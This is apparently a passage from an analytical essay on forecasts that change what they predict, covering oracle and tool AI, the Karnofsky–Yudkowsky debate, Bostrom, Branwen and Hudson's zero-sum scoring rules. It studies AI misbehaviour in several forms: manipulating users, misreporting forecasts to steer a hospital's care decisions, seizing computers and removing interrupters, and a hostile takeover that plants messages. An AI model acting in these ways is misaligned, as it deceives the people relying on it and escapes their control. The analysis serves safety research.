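For a single probability, a rule about starting points or solvers adds almost nothing, because every sound solver gives 0.4. Fixing the question matters more. If a scaffold always requests the probability of the event given that the predictor's answer stays hidden, and releases only that number, an honest predictor can't switch to forecasting the real world when someone will read its answer. No rule for choosing among answers would stop a dishonest predictor from reporting 0.5.

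A fixed rule helps more when the output is text. The predictor could supply a probability for each possible memo, and the scaffold could draw one using random numbers the predictor can't foresee. If one of the 1,000 tied memos would ruin the firm, one founder in 1,000 would receive it, whereas a predictor free to choose among them could give it to every founder. For the near-tie between buyers, the rule could require the oracle to report both companies with their probabilities, so a one-point difference would no longer decide which name investors see. The predictor could still mislead people by misstating the probabilities, but hidden occasions test those directly.

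But random drawing can't make a dangerous document safe. A contributor to the discussion of *Contest* described a case where a hostile AI takes control during a week when the oracle's answer stays hidden. The AI could then write the message that the oracle is trying to predict. An accurate oracle would pass that message on to people in the far more common case where they read its answer. If such a takeover were likely, a draw that delivered the AI's message would be likely too.

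## Tool-style oracles and who does the choosing

A counterfactual oracle avoids the founder's three forecasts by answering a different question. A tool-style oracle can work out all three and show them to its user, who then decides what to do.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools of this kind in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was criticising an organisation that hoped to make advanced AI safe by giving it the right goals, and he thought a system without goals would be safer.

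Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and look at another. He divides such a program into two steps. It first calculates from a fixed set of data which action would maximise some quantity P. It then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely results and other actions that would also score well. An agent performs the same first step but then carries out the action. He considers it a category error to describe the tool as "wanting" anything, and sees no reason to expect its summaries to be deceptive.

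If P is accuracy, a tool that followed this description would show the founder 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, since each would be correct if announced. That is already better than an oracle that reports only one of them.

### What the first step leaves open

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, objects that the calculation isn't as simple as it sounds. Google Maps can't check every possible route. A designer might use weighted A*, which favours roads that seem to lead towards the destination. It runs faster than an exhaustive search but guarantees only that the route takes no longer than a known multiple of the quickest route's time. If the quickest route takes 30 minutes and the multiple is 1.5, the program may display any route of up to 45 minutes, and the details of the algorithm determine which.

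Yudkowsky expects the same of any program that solves hard problems. Its answer depends both on its objective and on which options its algorithms generate easily. A driver might lose fifteen minutes as a result. In the founder's case, every candidate is equally accurate, so the algorithm can entirely determine which one the program chooses.

He also doubts that the summary is harmless. A chess program's full reason for a move may be a tree of billions of positions, which nobody can read. If the designers instead reward the program for explanations that people understand and believe, it begins to choose its words for their effect on the reader. In an example he borrows from a commenter, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient gives up on life and dies, so the forecast comes true and the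 disease is gone at no cost.

This example assumes a program that models the patient's reaction and scores the result. Karnofsky could reply that his tool does neither, which would be true of simple software. But a tool that answers the founder's question has to model her investors' reactions, because her chance of success depends on them.

### Deciding what to compute

Hard problems also require a program to decide how to search. In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines software that starts by planning which areas to explore first, which data to gather and how to use the available computers. The software scores plans by how likely they are to produce an acceptable solution in time. One high-scoring plan begins by acquiring more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt.

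Suppose each attempt has a one in a million chance of finding a solution, one computer makes 1,000 attempts a day, and the deadline is 30 days away. The chance of finishing in time is about 3% with one computer and about 95% with a hundred, even if the software has no preference about what the solution is used for.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition will push developers towards systems that act for themselves, because they are faster than systems that wait for human approval. Branwen adds that they should also be better at prediction, because they can learn which data to study, how long to think about each problem and when to consult an outside source.

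The gain can be large even for a simple task. Suppose a program has to locate the founder's threshold at 0.8 to within a thousandth, and can test whether repeated substitution from a given starting point ends high or low. If it uses the previous results to choose each starting point, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish in ten tests. With starting points drawn at random, it would need about 2,000.

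But this program doesn't interact with anything outside its own calculation. Branwen's argument gives developers a strong reason to let a predictor choose its questions and a weaker reason to let it rent computers.

In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of how a program should choose which computations to run. In their theory, the value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the final decision, minus what is lost by the delay. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), a summary of one chapter of the book, lists two cases in which computing isn't worthwhile: when the delay loses more than the computation gains, and when the result can't change the decision.

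The earlier investor gains 2 if the firm succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. At a 0.3 estimated chance of success, investing is worth −0.1, so the investor stays out. Suppose further analysis would move the estimate to 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability. The investor would still stay out at 0.1 but would invest at 0.5, where investing is worth +0.5, so the analysis is worth 0.25 before its cost. If it could only move the estimate to 0.28 or 0.32, the investor would stay out either way, and the analysis would be worth nothing.

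### When an aim about the search reaches the world

An oracle that manages its search by this theory has an aim, but the aim may concern only the search. Suppose the aim is to find a self-consistent forecast in as few steps as possible, and the oracle has just found one, 0.1. It stops, because another search can't improve on a forecast that is already correct.

An oracle that wants the firm to succeed would keep searching. If another search has a 50% chance of finding 0.9, it raises the firm's expected chance of success by 0.4. Even if the oracle required an expected gain of at least 0.1 percentage points from each search, it would continue as long as the next one had at least a 0.125% chance of finding 0.9. If an oracle's log records more searches after it had a correct answer, that is therefore some evidence of a further aim, although an oracle told to list every solution would leave the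 same log.

Some aims that seem to concern only the oracle's own forecasts still favour particular futures. In the earlier example of the founders, the stable forecasts are 0.3 and 0.9, and 0.9 has the better expected logarithmic score. An oracle that seeks the best expected score and has found 0.3 therefore has a reason to keep looking for 0.9. It has no interest in the firm as such, but it will work to find the forecast that makes the firm more likely to succeed.

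Bostrom's software has a preference about who controls the computers, because its plan would change if the same step lost it computers instead of gaining them. Swapping success and failure for the founder wouldn't change its plan, so it has no preference between her futures.

An oracle can also have a reason to influence the world if its aim covers more than one question. Branwen notes Bostrom's concerns that oracles might manipulate users into asking easy questions, or change the world so that questions about it become easier. An oracle that tried to minimise its work over a year might favour giving the founder an answer of 0.1, because the firm would ask no more questions if it closed.

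The oracle's aim therefore concerns only its search if it can choose only among computations within a fixed budget, gains nothing by giving one acceptable forecast rather than another, and treats each question separately. Karnofsky similarly limits the tool's choices in response to a related worry about tools that collect dangerous data. His tool works from fixed data, perhaps with a short list of safe queries set in advance. If it needs more data, it outputs a request with an explanation.

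These limits add almost no burden when the oracle estimates a single probability, because a few dozen rounds of repeated substitution take little compute. They would be a greater burden on an open-ended research question, where most of the work is deciding what to read next. An oracle that meets all three conditions still has discretion if it chooses its own starting point, but it has no aim to pursue through that choice.

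### Showing the whole curve

A tool could avoid selecting a forecast by showing the entire reaction function. The founder would see what would follow from every possible announcement, including the ones that would turn out wrong. Her adviser could see that 0.8 is a threshold and that announcing 0.4 would cause harm.

The tool still has to decide how finely to draw the curve. Suppose it calculates five points and joins them with straight lines:

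| Announced chance | Chance after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 0.185 |
| 0.50 | 0.417 |
| 0.75 | 0.739 |
| 1 | 0.950 |

Every point is correct, but the line crosses the diagonal only once, a little above 0.1, so the founder would conclude that the only self-consistent forecast was a bad one. Even a perfect drawing might mislead her, because between 0.8 and 0.9 the curve rises above the diagonal by less than half a percentage point, or about half a millimetre on a chart ten centimetres high.

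With several linked questions, the whole function is too large to display. Forecasts for twenty banks, each given to two decimal places, have about 10⁴⁰ possible combinations. The tool has to show a summary, and whatever produces the summary chooses what the user sees. Most of the function's values will also never be tested against an outcome.

### Listing every self-consistent forecast

A list is easier to read than a curve, and the user can check each entry by asking what would follow if someone announced it. It is harder to check that the list is complete. Repeated substitution from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 returns 0.1 each time, so a tool might reasonably list only that value. For a single probability, the designers can prevent this by having the tool test all 101 values at two decimal places and look for every point where the error is zero or changes sign. This would miss solutions only if an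 even number of them lay between neighbouring values.

The order matters if users tend to take what comes first. Suppose 70% of founders announce the first forecast on the list and the rest split evenly between the other two. The average chance of success is then about 33% if the tool lists low numbers first and about 77% if it lists high numbers first. Shuffling the list would remove the tool's influence through ordering.

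A tool that chooses which forecasts to show has more influence over the outcome when there are more to choose from. For the twenty separate banks described earlier, there are about a million combinations of stable forecasts, and a newspaper's editors might ask to see ten. In half of all combinations, a given bank has a 0.9 chance of a run. If the ten were drawn at random, all of them would include that forecast about one time in a thousand. A tool that picked the ten itself could make sure they all did. The editors could then compare all ten carefully and still publish a forecast that would probably close the bank.

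*Tools versus agents* makes a related argument about lists of plans. If a plan begins with killing people one after another, its users will stop after the first few deaths, so a tool that ranks plans by how well they would work won't list it. The tool will list only plans that people won't want to stop, at least until it is too late. Ranking by success therefore selects for plans that appeal to their users, even if nobody asked for appealing plans.

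This follows only if the tool predicts how users will react to each plan. It could instead score every plan as though someone will carry it out in full. The murderous plan might appear at the top of the list, where users could see and reject it.

The choice of forecast also depends on who the user is. If the tool gives the list to the founder alone, she will presumably announce 0.9, while an investor betting against her firm would announce 0.1. Either forecast would be accurate if published, so the choice is now made by someone with a known interest in the result instead of by the oracle. That person can at least explain the choice and answer for it.

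If everyone sees the list, nobody chooses a number from it. Heitzig's formula for reactions to ranges then gives the firm about a 41% chance, so every number on the list is wrong.

### A forecast for each response

In the founder's question, the forecast can affect the outcome by changing what her investors do. A tool can avoid this loop by making a separate forecast for each way they might respond. For example, the firm might have a 0.9 chance of success if a certain fund invests and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't. Each of these forecasts has a single correct value, and the fund can use them to decide whether to invest.

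Rubi Hudson examines this approach in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Her first example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. As with the vaccination campaign, no single forecast matches the risk that results from announcing it. A predictor that maximised its score would announce exactly 70%. The hospital would then withhold the extra care, and 90% of these patients would die.

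With separate forecasts, the honest answers are a 90% risk without care and a 20% risk with it. But a predictor optimized for its score has a new incentive to misreport. The expected squared error of an honest forecast is 0.09 for an untreated patient and 0.16 for a treated one, so the predictor scores better if the hospital withholds care. It can cause this by forecasting a 95% risk for treated patients. The false forecast is never tested, because the hospital then treats no one.

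Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two predictors and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. The hospital acts on the most favourable forecast it receives for each option. Under this scoring, a predictor gains nothing by influencing the decision, because an easier case raises every predictor's score equally.

Suppose one predictor falsely claims that the risk with care is 95%, while the other honestly reports 20%. The hospital gives the care, and the lying predictor ends up 0.56 points behind, according to a new calculation using squared error. If both lie, either can gain a 0.56-point lead by switching to the truth. A predictor that falsely reported a 10% risk without care would lead the hospital to withhold care, but it would then lose by 0.64 points.

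Hudson proves that when all the predictors know the true probabilities, the user takes the best option in every equilibrium. The user never has to tell the predictors what counts as a good outcome. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones have this property, so developers are unlikely to arrive at it by accident. A user could find the best of 1,024 options in ten comparisons by repeatedly splitting them in half.

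The guarantee of honesty is weaker for options that the user doesn't take. Predictors have no incentive to misreport these options, but often no strict incentive to forecast them exactly either. Choosing at random also helps with this. With competing predictors, the user can limit the random choice to options that would be acceptable anyway, so the hospital never has to risk a disastrous treatment to keep the forecasts honest.

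Hudson also tested the method in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated user mostly chose the actions that the forecasts made look best. Hudson deliberately let the training account for how the models' forecasts affected the user's choice, which rewards the models for steering that choice.

Models trained on their own score became very accurate about the actions the user took, because they learned to push the user towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy rose across all actions and the user's results kept improving.

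In another experiment, further training with the zero-sum score removed steering from models that had already learned it, at least as well as training that ignored the forecasts' influence. The most effective version had two slightly different forecasts from the same model compete. These are small simulations in which the researcher wrote down every option in advance. Hudson lists real-world data and predictors with different information as the next steps.

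A tool that suggested the options itself would regain much of its influence. A forecast can also influence the outcome when the options are loosely specified. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without specifying the meal. If the tool predicts that the diner won't enjoy a restaurant, the diner might order something cheap there and be disappointed. Similarly, "if investors fund the firm" could mean an investment of a hundred thousand or two million. If the forecast affects the amount, there may again be several correct forecasts for the same option.

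Competition between predictors can favor one outcome in such a case. Suppose two predictors compete under the zero-sum rule on the founder's original question, with squared error, and the tool announces their average. If both say 0.9, one of them can gain by switching to 0.6. The average is then 0.75, the firm's chance falls to 0.739, and 0.6 is closer to that chance than 0.9 is. If both say 0.1, neither can gain by moving. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to say 0.1, and the firm then probably fails, even though neither predictor gains from its failure.

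Forecasts for each response also work best when one person controls the response. Suppose a firm has a 0.9 chance of succeeding if all ten investors join and a 0.1 chance otherwise. With the earlier payoffs, investing is worth +1.7 to each investor if the others join and −0.7 if they don't. The tool can report these values accurately, but each investor still has to guess whether the other nine will join, whereas a single public forecast of 0.9 would have removed the need to guess.

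### Queries, samples and averages

Developers who build forecasters from language models can let the system write its own search queries, produce several forecasts and combine them. Each of these steps can be part of the search procedure. For example, a system that looks first for news of failed startups may start with a low estimate.

The combining rule matters when samples land on different self-consistent forecasts. Suppose a system produces eleven forecasts for the founder, six at 0.1 and five at 0.9. The median is 0.1, which is correct once announced. The mean is about 0.46, but announcing it gives the firm a 37.5% chance, so the forecast is wrong. If one sample switches from 0.1 to 0.9, the median jumps to 0.9, while the mean rises to 0.54, and announcing that gives the firm a 46% chance. The median therefore keeps the forecast accurate but lets a single sample move the firm's chance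 from 10% to 90%, whereas the mean spreads the influence across all the samples but produces a wrong forecast.

Testing a system on past questions can't reveal these effects, because its forecasts never reached the people involved. Developers would have to assign combining rules at random to live questions, publish the forecasts and compare how often the events happened under each rule. If one question in a hundred had stable forecasts at 0.1 and 0.9, and one rule always chose the lower forecast while the other always chose the higher, the overall rates would differ by 0.8 percentage points. For events that happen about half the time, developers would need roughly 31,000 questions under each rule before that difference was twice its standard error. They would need far fewer if they first used the predictor's curves to pick out the questions with several solutions, provided those curves were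 right.
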